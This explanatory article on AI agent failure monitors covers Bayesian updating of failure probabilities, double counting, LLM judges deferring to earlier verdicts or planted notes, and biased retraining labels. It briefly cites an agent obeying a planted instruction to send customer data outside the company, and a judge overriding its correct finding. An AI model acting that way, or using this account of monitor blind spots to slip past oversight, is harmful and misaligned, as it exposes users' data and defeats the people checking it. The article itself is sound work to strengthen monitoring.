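Converting the odds back into a probability gives tomorrow's *q*.

Suppose a deployment has *q* = 0.001 when it starts to fail, and every log from then on has a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability of failure rises to 2.7% on the first day, 20% on the second, 65% on the third and 92% on the fourth. A monitor without memory would start from the long-run rate every day and never get above 9%. A monitor that stores only its alerts would treat each day without an alert as proof that the deployment was healthy, so its estimate would stay at 2% for as long as the failure lasted.

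With an alert threshold of 50%, the monitor that carries its probability forward would catch this failure on the third day. It would still miss the 36% of such episodes that end sooner. The calculation assumes that the logs are independent of each other, given whether the deployment is failing. If a healthy agent runs the same unusual but harmless command every day, the third log adds almost no evidence beyond the first, and multiplying by 10 each time would produce a false alarm with a high estimated probability of failure.

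*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI agent that looks for the cause of a failure. The agent keeps a belief about each possible repair and updates it after each attempt. It keeps those beliefs when it returns to an earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't have to relearn that a repair failed.

### What a 50% threshold assumes

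With a threshold of 50%, the monitor raises an alert when the new odds exceed one, so the likelihood ratio *L* has to exceed (1 − *π*)/*π*. For a deployment rated 0.001 yesterday, *π* is 0.0028 and *L* has to exceed about 356. For one rated 0.9, *π* is 0.72 and *L* only has to exceed about 0.39, so the monitor repeats its alert even if today's log is twice as probable for a healthy deployment as for a failing one.

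This is correct if all errors are equally bad, even though it looks biased against new failures. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed failure has a loss of *k*. If the probability of failure is *x*, the expected loss is 1 − *x* for raising an alert and *kx* for staying silent, so the monitor should raise an alert when *x* exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the threshold is 50%, and no other threshold gives fewer errors. Fewer than three in a thousand deployments like the first one are failing, so a mildly suspicious log usually comes from a healthy deployment.

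The two errors are rarely equally harmful. An alert about an unknown failure may prevent days of damage, while another alert about a failure that staff are already repairing gives them almost no new information. If missing an unknown failure is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the first deployment needs a likelihood ratio of only 3.6. The factor of 99 is arbitrary, but whatever the factor, the probabilities were already correct, so an operator who wants to catch more new failures should lower the threshold and leave yesterday's information in the monitor.

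### Counting the same evidence twice

Yesterday's probability already includes the evidence behind yesterday's alert, so a monitor that also treats the alert as a new fact counts that evidence twice. Social network researchers call this *data incest*, which *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) describes as the inadvertent reuse of earlier actions as information. *Social Learning in a Human Society* (2014) gives the example of a diner whose poor rating of a restaurant influences another person's rating, which she then takes as independent confirmation of her own.

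Suppose the monitor's log check flags 60% of failing deployments and 0.5% of quiet ones, as the monitor without memory did. A flagged log then has a likelihood ratio of 120, and an unflagged log has one of about 0.40. After a long run of unflagged logs, a deployment's probability of failure settles near 0.1%. One day, something harmless triggers the log check, and no later log is flagged. The operator has set the alert threshold at 20%.

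| Day | Log check | Correct probability | Probability if yesterday's alert counts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flagged | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | clean | 10% | 93% |
| 3 | clean | 3% | 99% |
| 4 | clean | 1% | 99% |

With the correct calculation, the monitor withdraws the alert after one day. In the last column, it multiplies the odds by 120 each morning because it raised an alert the day before, while a clean log divides them by only 2.5. It therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to a failure that never happened, and more clean logs of this kind will never change that. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same process in models that refine an answer repeatedly. A confident wrong prediction is fed back as if it were reliable evidence, so the error reinforces itself and the model settles on a false answer.

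Removing the alert from the monitor's inputs may not keep it from counting the same evidence twice. If an alert opens an incident ticket, and the monitor reads the deployment's incident notes the next day, the same evidence comes back looking like an independent report. People can miss such loops too. In an experiment with pairs of people, *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) found exchanges that could lead to double counting in 79% of cases and changed decisions in 21%. The participants did not write down their private observations, so double counting may not have caused those changes.

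### Probabilities, expiry and separate thresholds

The simplest remedy is to carry forward yesterday's probability instead of yesterday's alert. Designers of digital receivers faced the same choice. Some receivers decide what each symbol was, then use that decision to subtract the symbol's interference from the next one. If the decision was wrong, the subtraction biases the next decision, and *Low-Complexity Soft-Decision Detection for Combating DFE Burst Errors in IM/DD Links* (2023) explains that the run of errors ends only when the receiver gets a symbol right despite the bias.

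Receivers that feed back their own past decisions usually still do better than those without feedback, according to *Soft-In Soft-Out DFE and Bi-directional DFE* (2011). But in one design that repeatedly passes information back and forth, feeding back firm decisions made the receivers considerably worse. *Iterative Decision Feedback Equalization Using Online Prediction* (2018) reports that feeding back probabilities instead partly solves the problem, because doubtful symbols then have less influence.

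A company that has stored only alerts can weight them by the monitor's precision. The monitor without memory has a precision of 55%, so an alert from it yesterday means a 0.002 + 0.798 × 0.55 ≈ 44% chance of failure today, before anyone reads the new log. A monitor trained on true outcomes would treat that alert as a confirmed failure and assume 80%. The company could also ignore old alerts and score the original record again. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a failure monitor for AI agents, estimates risk from everything the agent has done and observed so far, and warns when the estimate first reaches a threshold. This avoids copying old verdicts, but rereading the full record each day could become expensive for a deployment that runs for months.

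Alerts should also expire. Suppose staff confirm a failure and no further evidence arrives. The chance that the deployment is still failing is 80% after one day, 64% after two, 51% after three and 41% after four, so with a 50% threshold the alert should lapse on the fourth day. A 41% chance of failure is still far from safe, so the lapse should prompt a new check. Aero-VPA treats old commands in this way. Each command is valid for at most about a third of a second, and the drone brakes if no newer one arrives. Aero-VPA's warning score rises immediately with new signs of trouble, then falls by a tenth of the remaining difference at each step. Gradual decay doesn't make up for a poor score, however. The designers traced 27 crashes in detail, and the score had not triggered the brakes in the last second before any of them.

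*MOON* (2026) uses a more abrupt expiry for agents that navigate from camera images and written directions. A long visual history can keep such an agent on the wrong course after a mistake, so MOON clears the history when an alarm goes off and leaves the agent otherwise unchanged. A failure monitor should clear its memory less readily, because it would lose the weak evidence of the past few days along with its mistakes.

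The last remedy is to set a separate threshold for each action an alert can trigger. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested one agent monitor at two settings. The strict setting raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures, so it suits automatic resets of the agent. The looser setting caught 85.2% of failures with a precision of 86.4%, so it suits alerts sent to a person.

For the fleet, the operator could use a threshold of 20% for deployments with no known failure and 50% for those with a failure on file. The lower threshold is right if missing an unknown failure is four times as bad as a false alarm. With the log check above, a first flagged log raises the probability to 26%. With a single threshold of 50%, the monitor would not alert until a second flagged log, and its onset recall would be close to zero. The 20% threshold raises onset recall to about 60% but produces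 about five false alarms a day.

Staff should decide when a deployment moves to the higher threshold. If the monitor's own alerts triggered the move, a false alarm would raise the threshold for a healthy deployment, and the monitor would then need stronger evidence to report that deployment's first real failure.

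## Do language-model monitors defer to earlier verdicts?

If a monitor combines yesterday's alert with today's log by a formula, an engineer can see how much weight the alert gets, but nobody sets that weight when a language model reads both as text. Researchers have tested the effect of earlier verdicts mostly on *LLM judges*, language models that grade or classify other material. In most of these experiments, an earlier verdict changed the next one even when the earlier one contained no information about the case. Two of the studies below concern judges of AI agents' work, one concerns a monitor of cryptocurrency payments, and the rest cover similar tasks, such as grading texts and deciding refunds. None isolates how reading its own past alerts affects a monitor of AI agents.

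### How an earlier verdict gets into the prompt

If a monitor runs many checks in one conversation, its previous answers are still there when the next log arrives. If a cheaper detector runs first, its risk score may appear in the monitor's prompt. A summary or handover note may mention that somebody has already reviewed the agent. A system that looks up similar incidents also retrieves their recorded outcomes. Designers often add this material on purpose. OpenAI, for example, gives its investigating agent information from previous incidents.

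*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgement to shift towards a value stated beforehand. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

A monitor can be right to change its answer after reading an earlier verdict, because by Bayes' rule an alert from a fairly accurate monitor should raise the estimated probability of a failure. To separate this justified updating from deference, experimenters can show the monitor a verdict drawn at random, which adds no information. But the monitor doesn't know that the verdict is random, so its score would change even if it gave genuine verdicts exactly the right weight. Such a result shows only that the two judgements are not independent, which matters to an operator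 who counts them as separate evidence. A better test is to give the monitor evidence that settles the case. An earlier verdict should then make almost no difference, so if it changes the score much, the monitor is giving it too much weight.

### Random scores and runs of answers

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The plainest prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second version added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

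Across 192,000 calls, the third version lowered the average score of seven models by more than uncertainty from the choice of texts could explain. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

If the models had treated the prior score as information, a prior score of 1.0 should have lowered their own score more than a 3.9 did. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when shown a prior score, and the value of that prior score made almost no difference. On one summary, the value did matter, and the scores given after a prior 1.0 and a prior 3.9 differed by about 0.8 points. The attempt number may also account for part of the drop, since it appeared only alongside the prior score.

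Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. On those, GPT-4.1 found the right class 21.6% of the time without the old label and 11.3% of the time with it in the prompt. For the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and 17 of its answers changed to the wrong label.

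This result shows that a wrong label does harm, but it doesn't show whether old labels do harm on balance, because GPT-4.1 was given only wrong ones. Without a label, GPT-4.1 was right on about 49% of the 441 messages, almost the same accuracy as the old classifier, so the old classifier's actual labels would have deserved some weight.

Changing the prompt to reduce this deference had mixed results. On one summary, the prior score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 with an instruction to reason through each criterion first. The warning removed the average loss of accuracy on messages with an assigned wrong label. But on messages that the old classifier got wrong, the old label reduced corrections from 30% to 23% even with the warning.

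Earlier answers to other questions can also affect a verdict. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier answers that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The usual answer changed in 15% of the comparisons. Five earlier answers had as much effect as 50, and the effect was at least twice as large on items that a model had answered inconsistently in fresh conversations, which would correspond to a monitor's borderline logs.

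It is unclear how much of this is imitation. A mixed history moved the answers by 10 percentage points and a run of "no" moved them by 11, so most of the shift after a run of "no" came from having any history at all. The direction of the shift is also unclear. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", but under the paper's formula the negative score after a run of "no" means fewer "no" answers. In a follow-up on two models, runs of "no" and runs of "yes" both made "yes" more likely. Temkit's main advice is to start a fresh conversation for each item, which avoids the effect in either direction.

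### A judge that copied a score, and a system that ignored the judge

*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector first gives each transaction a risk score. One agent then collects evidence, another retrieves regulations, and an LLM judge decides whether to flag the transaction. A gate cancels the judge's flag if the cited regulations don't support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet that a second model scores at 0.90 or higher.

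The researchers showed the judge identical evidence twice, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. With the system's own prompt and its usual model, Llama 3.1 8B, the judge flagged none of the real transactions at 0.10 and all of them at 0.90.

This is excusable for two reasons. The prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score. Relying on the detector was also reasonable, because it had an AUC of 0.87 and the evidence consisted of unnamed numerical features. Chaughule and colleagues therefore wrote cases whose readable facts showed a clear violation of the rules or clear compliance, and attached a misleading score to each. Llama 3.1 8B followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, which is deference by the stricter test. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 16%.

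The score had less effect when the prompt called it an uncertain estimate. On the readable cases, raising the score from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the 8B model's flag rate by 96 percentage points with the system's prompt and by 48 points with the prompt that called the score uncertain. For the 70B model, the increase fell from 15 points to 5.

A judge can copy a score without affecting what the system does. To test whether the judge's verdict caused the final decision, Chaughule and colleagues replaced one component's output at a time with a neutral one and recomputed the decision. A neutral judge abstains, a neutral rule never fires, and a neutral gate lets every flag through. If the decision changes, the replaced component helped cause the original decision.

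The components interact, so the researchers also computed each one's *Shapley value*, which is its average effect over all combinations of the others being on or off. Over 120 cases, the system flagged a case with probability 0.587. The wallet rule contributed 0.554 to this probability, the judge 0.119 and the gate −0.087. The judge's contribution consisted entirely of false alarms on legitimate transactions, and the gate cancelled most of them.

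Finally, the researchers gave the judge one score and the fixed rules another. Raising only the score given to the judge from 0.1 to 0.9 took the Llama judge from flagging nothing to flagging everything, but the system's final flag rate rose by 3.7 percentage points. Anyone who relied on the judge's written justifications would have credited it with decisions that the wallet rule made. In early runs, the researchers nearly concluded that the judge had no influence, because the server had been silently cutting off its prompt.

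Hiding the score from the judge did not make its verdict independent. The Llama judge then flagged every case. Qwen2.5 14B had flagged none of the eight illicit transactions when it could see the score. Without the score, it flagged them 75% of the time, but it also flagged 72% of the legitimate transactions with high detector scores and 37% of those with low ones.

The investigating agent had seen the scores, and they affected how it worked. Counts of wallet look-ups, tool errors and similar traces were enough to separate high-scored cases from low-scored ones with an AUC of 0.80. Evidence given to a monitor of AI agents would reveal an earlier alert in the same way if the investigator who gathered it already knew about that alert.

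### Judges that check for themselves

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the monitoring of AI agents, although its judges assessed whether an agent had completed its task, not whether it had misbehaved. The judges were four models, which received the full record of the agent's actions and had tools, such as database queries, to inspect the result. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdict.

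Each model first judged a case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The model then judged the case three more times with a note in the prompt stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The models were right about three times in four without the note, so the note was wrong about three times in four.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note |
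|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |

All four models changed wrong verdicts more often than correct ones, so the evidence had some influence. But the note also led them to overturn verdicts in cases that the evidence had settled. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly transferred all 200 customer records, then failed the work, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment". Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to classify such reversals. According to the panel, the judge had reached the right conclusion before overriding it in 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's.

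In a separate test, Sonnet deferred much more to a verdict attributed to a domain expert than to one attributed to an earlier LLM judge, which is closer to a monitor's own past alert. Sonnet first marked which types of error an agent's run contained. When it was told in a note that an expert had found further errors, it added 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note named the LLM judge instead, it added 38%.

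On the first day of a failure, the previous day's record shows a healthy deployment, so the relevant notes are those that wrongly describe the work as complete. After reading such notes, the four judges passed between 12% and 28% of the failed runs that they had previously judged correctly. If the monitor without memory in the running example lost the same share of its first-day alerts, it would catch between 86 and 105 onsets instead of 119. The loss would probably be smaller, since a past alert has less authority than an expert. On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges reversed more correct verdicts after notes alleging failure than after notes alleging success, which suggests that a false alarm may be harder to drop than a false all-clear.

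A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful reversals from 30% to 12%. Across the four judges, about a third of the helpful reversals came from a new check that the note had prompted, so telling a monitor to ignore all history can remove useful checks.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot in which an agent repeatedly revised its work, and a judge accepted or rejected each revision after reading the work, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Of the revisions the judge accepted, 44% had made the results worse, as measured by simulated users whom the judge could not observe. The judge made no such errors on a task where the work itself showed whether it succeeded. Missing evidence therefore seems a likelier cause of the errors than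 the verdict history, but the pilot did not vary the history separately.

### Recorded outcomes pull one way and case facts the other

The facts and the verdict in a retrieved past case can have opposite effects on a model's decision. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide refund and claim requests under written policies. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some attempts and denied in others, and showed the model three past cases with each request. Each past case was a near-copy of the request, with a few details changed so that the policy clearly favoured approval or denial. The researchers varied the facts and the recorded decisions separately.

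| Recorded decision on the past cases | Approval rate, facts favour approval | Approval rate, facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without past cases, the approval rate was 55.1%. Changing the decisions recorded in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 42 percentage points on average, which looks like imitation. But when past cases were shown without decisions, the approval rate was 26 points lower if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, possibly because the new request looked weak by comparison. For example, if the limit for a refund is two hours of play and three past customers played for less, a request after three hours looks worse next to theirs.

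That comparison could legitimately help identify what a request lacks. If that were its only effect, it should mainly lower approval of requests that people would deny. Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests. The effect was about the same on requests they approved (25 points) as on those they denied (23 points), although both estimates have wide intervals. When the past cases include correct decisions, the two effects partly cancel. Approval was 44.1% after correctly approved cases and 28.7% after correctly denied ones, both below the 55.1% without past cases.

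The recorded decisions had more influence when the past cases resembled the current request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their decisions moved approval by 9 points instead of 43. The effect of the facts fell less, from 29 to 22 points.

If these results carry over to monitoring, a deployment's own recent logs would influence the monitor most, because they are often nearly identical to today's. If the monitor missed a failure on Monday and the log was filed as quiet, that verdict could lead it to miss the same failure on Tuesday. The facts in past logs could instead push the monitor away from its earlier verdict, since a serious past failure might make today's milder one look harmless by comparison.

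Yao and colleagues also tried having a model redecide each past case from its facts before showing it. When a quarter of the stored decisions were reversed at random, showing them unchanged shifted new decisions 18 points toward the errors. Showing the redecided cases instead reduced the shift to at most 10 points. However, the model that redecided the cases made errors of its own, and the method missed its target of a 70% reduction on the measure planned in advance, which counts those errors.

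### Scoring first and adding history afterwards

Since warnings are unreliable, it's safer to keep earlier verdicts out of the prompt and combine them with the model's score afterward. The language model scores today's log in a fresh conversation. An engineer measures that score's likelihood ratio on old logs with known outcomes, and Bayes' rule combines the ratio with yesterday's probability, as in the previous section. Yesterday's evidence is then weighted by its measured accuracy, and an auditor can see how much of an alert came from earlier logs.

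For instance, if the language model gives two deployments the same score, with a likelihood ratio of 40, a prior failure probability of 0.28% would rise to about 10%, and one of 72% would rise to 99%. The method works only if the evidence is also gathered without access to the earlier verdicts, as the Bitcoin audit showed.

The drawback is that some failures are visible only across several steps. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks in business agents, describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback for a product team. The agent collects internal notes, extracts customer identifiers, and accepts a planted instruction to share the summary outside the company. It then sends the summary to the requested recipient. A judge that sees only that last action may approve it because it looks ordinary.

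Combining separate scores doesn't always solve this. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the risk scores of an agent's steps into one score for the whole trajectory, which helps when an early step is suspicious and the final answer isn't. But suppose that failing and healthy agents both read customer data on 10% of days and send files outside the company on 10% of days, so each action has a likelihood ratio of 1. If failing agents do both on the same day 8% of the time and healthy ones 0.1% of the time, the combination has a ratio of 80. A monitor that scores the actions separately and multiplies the results gets 1 and misses the warning sign.

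The monitor should therefore see earlier actions but not earlier verdicts on them. *RATION* (2026) does part of this with fixed rules instead of a language model. It keeps running totals of what an agent has done and checks each proposed action against them, so it can catch violations that build up over many small steps. However, its past interventions affect later checks. When an agent exceeds a behavioural threshold, *RATION* prompts the agent to reconsider and multiplies that threshold by 1.5 to avoid repeated interruptions. After three interventions, the threshold is almost 3.4 times its original value, so an agent that has set off several alarms can do more before it sets off the next.

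Removing verdicts from a language model's prompt also doesn't remove the effect that Yao and colleagues found, which comes from the facts themselves. An operator could reduce it by having the model score today's log alone and then with the earlier actions included. If the second score is higher, the earlier actions may reveal a failure that spans several days. If it is lower, the earlier actions may explain the suspicious action or may only make it look mild by comparison, so a person should check before the monitor drops the alert.

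## How do alerts shape the labels used for retraining and scoring?

Few companies can check every deployment every day, so staff usually check the ones the monitor flags. Engineers then use the recorded findings as labels to score the monitor and train its next version.

The monitor that catches only 36% of failing days when it runs on its own past alerts raises no false alarms, so in the running example staff investigate 354 deployment-days and confirm a failure on each. If the company records all the remaining days as quiet, its files contain 354 failing days instead of 990, a failure rate of 0.35% instead of 0.99%. Measured against these files, the monitor's recall is 100%. Its onset recall is also 100%, although it actually catches 10% of failures on their first day, because the files date the start of each episode to the day the monitor first flagged it.

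### Outcomes that nobody checked

A court has a similar gap in its records when it evaluates a tool that predicts which defendants will miss their hearings. It learns the outcome only for defendants whom a judge released, because someone in jail cannot miss a hearing. Researchers call outcomes recorded in this way *selective labels*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for the evaluation come from the decision system that people want to improve. The company's records are worse than the court's in one respect, because the company enters a 0 for a deployment that nobody checked, while the court leaves a jailed defendant's outcome blank.

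A company can work out from its files what fewer alerts would have missed, because staff checked every day that would no longer be flagged, but not what additional alerts would have found. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a method called contraction, which partly gets around this by using differences between decision-makers. For example, if one team investigates every deployment with a risk above 5% and another only those above 20%, the company can use the first team's files to test monitors that would raise fewer alerts than that team's own. The comparison between teams is fair only if they look after similar deployments, and it doesn't cover failures in deployments that the monitor rated below 5%.

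Medical researchers call the same problem *verification bias*. Doctors often reserve a costly or invasive examination for patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes (1983) warned that leaving out the unexamined patients can seriously bias estimates of the first test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate).

The bias can be large. The monitor without memory flags 1,089 days, 594 of them failing and 495 quiet. If engineers leave out the unchecked days, its recall (594/594) and false positive rate (495/495) are both 100%. If they count unchecked days as quiet, the false positive rate is about 0.5%, which is correct, but recall is still 100% when it should be 60%. Precision is correct at 55% either way because it depends only on flagged days. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds that precision stays unbiased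 only if the decision to check depended on nothing but the test result.

Begg and Greenes' correction assumes that unchecked cases have the same failure rate as checked cases with the same test result. If staff also checked 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged days and found four failures, the correction would give an estimate of about 396 failures across all the unflagged days, and a recall of 60%. If staff had instead chosen the 1,000 days because users had complained, and found 40 failures, the same calculation would give a recall of 13%. Choosing the days at random avoids this error, as the section on counting missed failures explains.

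### From alerts to the next monitor

When failures are missing from the records, a monitor retrained on those records can learn to miss similar failures. During the 100 days, 707 failing days occur on deployments that the 36% monitor did not flag the day before. The monitor catches a tenth of these, about 71, and staff record them as failures. The other 636 go into the files as quiet days. An engineer then trains a new monitor on these files.

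The new monitor's predictions depend on why the old one missed those failures. If all of them involved a tool that the old monitor ignored, every failure with that tool has the label 0, and the new monitor learns to predict no failures with it. If the old monitor missed failures by chance, so that the missed logs look like the caught ones, the new monitor learns probabilities that are ten times too low. For example, if 90% of the logs of some kind come from failing deployments, only 9% of them have the label 1. With an alert threshold of 20%, the new monitor would never flag a deployment that it had not flagged the day before.

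The records are accurate for deployments that the old monitor flagged yesterday, because it tracked each failure it caught until the failure ended. The recorded continuation probability is therefore still 0.80, but the recorded onset probability has fallen from 0.2% to 0.07%. A failure yesterday now appears to multiply today's risk by about 1,100 instead of 400, so the new monitor relies even more on yesterday's outcome. If the misses were due to chance, the new monitor has become the copy rule, which scores an F1 of 0.80 on the files but raises no alerts in live use.

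### Police patrols and the urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest formal account of a runaway loop. It examines software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Crimes that officers discover on patrol go into those records, but officers can discover crimes only where the software has sent them.

In the model, one officer patrols one of two areas each day. An urn contains a ball for every recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

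If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls in the urn settles at a random value rather than at half, and the balls in the urn at the start determine how likely each value is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the records never show that the two areas have the same crime rate.

Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. Let *x* be area A's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a visit to each area uncovers a crime. The share of new balls that are red is then, on average,

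λ_A *x* / (λ_A *x* + λ_B (1 − *x*)).

With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, this is always smaller than *x*, so A's share keeps shrinking. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share tends to zero, even though A has 48% of the crime. The loop in effect counts the crime rate twice, because the rate affects both where the officer goes and what the officer finds there.

The proof does not give the speed of this drift, which is extremely slow for rates this close. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, area A would on average still have about 40% of the balls after more than 400 years of daily patrols. Larger differences between the rates speed up the loop, and so does discarding older data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed each ball with a probability of 1% a day. Eventually every patrol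 went to the first area, which should have received 56.7% of them. A company that retrains its monitor only on recent months also discards older data.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because residents can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error completely. But by their formula, giving reports half the weight in the example with rates of 10% and 11% would leave area A with 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. Even imperfect independent information could therefore prevent most of the error.

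The correction discards a larger share of discovered crimes in areas the officer visits more often. If the officer spends 90% of days in area A and the rest in area B, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The remaining crimes are then proportional to the true crime rates. In simulations, the same correction brought the forecasts of PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the correct split between areas without any change to the program.

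The model assumes that officers and residents detect crime at its true rate, that patrols do not deter crime, and that the software uses only a count for each area. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if detection rates differ from true rates. The correction also requires some visits to both areas. Officers can visit the quieter area as long as the urn contains a ball for it, but staff who check only flagged deployments have no records from the rest to reweight.

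Later work moved beyond the urn model of two areas and a count. In 2018 the same group published *Decision making with limited feedback*, on error bounds for policing and for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even if the data include every relevant variable. Unlike an urn, a trained model can also generalise, so a monitor that learns to recognise one kind of failure may get better at recognising another.

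### A verifier that approves everything in one region

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tests how much this generalisation helps. In its system, a cheap model answers questions and a second model, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger model replaces the rejected answers, and the cheap model trains on the replacements. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts go to the user and never produce a correction for the cheap model to train on.

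In their synthetic experiment, Rajput and colleagues used a simple classifier instead of a language model to sort random points into ten classes. The verifier approved every answer in a region that contained 70% of the points. They ran eight rounds of retraining with each of 20 random seeds. The wrong answers that the verifier could detect fell by nearly half, from about 10% of all answers to 5.5%, while the wrong answers it accepted fell by only a quarter, from 33% to 25%. When the verifier rechecked the delivered answers, it rejected 4.6% of them, so a dashboard based on its verdicts would have shown less than a fifth of the true error rate.

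The classifier generalised, but not enough to remove most of the hidden errors, and poor training data explain little of what remained. When the classifier was trained only on rejected answers, its own error rate ended at 30.4% with the flawed verifier and 28.3% with a perfect one. The flawed verifier therefore added about two percentage points, and the classifier would probably have made the other errors anyway. The experiment is much stronger evidence that a verifier's blind spot distorts scoring than that it seriously harms retraining. Rajput and colleagues also acknowledge that some lasting error follows almost automatically from the design.

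In another version, the classifier also trained on the accepted answers as if they were all correct, and by the end 30% of delivered answers were wrong instead of 25%. A company does something similar when it records every unflagged day as quiet. Leaving those labels blank would be safer, although it would not reveal the missed failures.

The experiments with real language models gave a different result. Qwen2.5-7B was the cheap model, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and the task was school mathematics problems. By the verifier's estimate, about 3% of delivered answers were wrong in every round, while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. But retraining made the cheap model worse, so the experiment could not show whether hidden errors persist in a model that otherwise improves. The results also come from a single training run. The gap between the estimated and true error rates is probably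 too large to be due to chance, but the rates could change differently between rounds in another run.

Rajput and colleagues also measured how often the verifier accepts wrong answers without any retraining. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%, but GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. If AI agents' failures also become harder to recognise as the agents improve, an unchanged monitor will miss more of them each year while its recorded recall stays at 100%.

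It is hard to know how often such loops do damage in practice. Paleyes and colleagues list feedback loops among the known problems of monitoring deployed models. But Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of safeguards for deployed models and found that relatively few had tested the safeguards in realistic settings or over long periods.

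### Alerts that prevent the recorded failure

An alert can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a monitor warns that an agent is likely to delete a customer's files, and staff remove the agent's permission to do so. The failure never occurs, so the alert is recorded as a false alarm.

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) write that in medicine, the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at preventing bad outcomes, the faster the model appears to get worse. They add that refitting the model may not be the best response. If an engineer retrains an AI monitor on prevented failures that are labeled as non-failures, the monitor learns to treat the warning signs as harmless.

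Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how alerts can distort outcome labels, using records from a published hospital model. They took patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, assigned some of them a treatment, and changed some of the bad outcomes in that group to good ones. The model's AUC fell sharply as the treatment became more common and more effective, although the model's predictions had not changed. In a second simulation, alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. In relative terms, recall then appeared about 40% lower than it really was, and precision about 65% lower.

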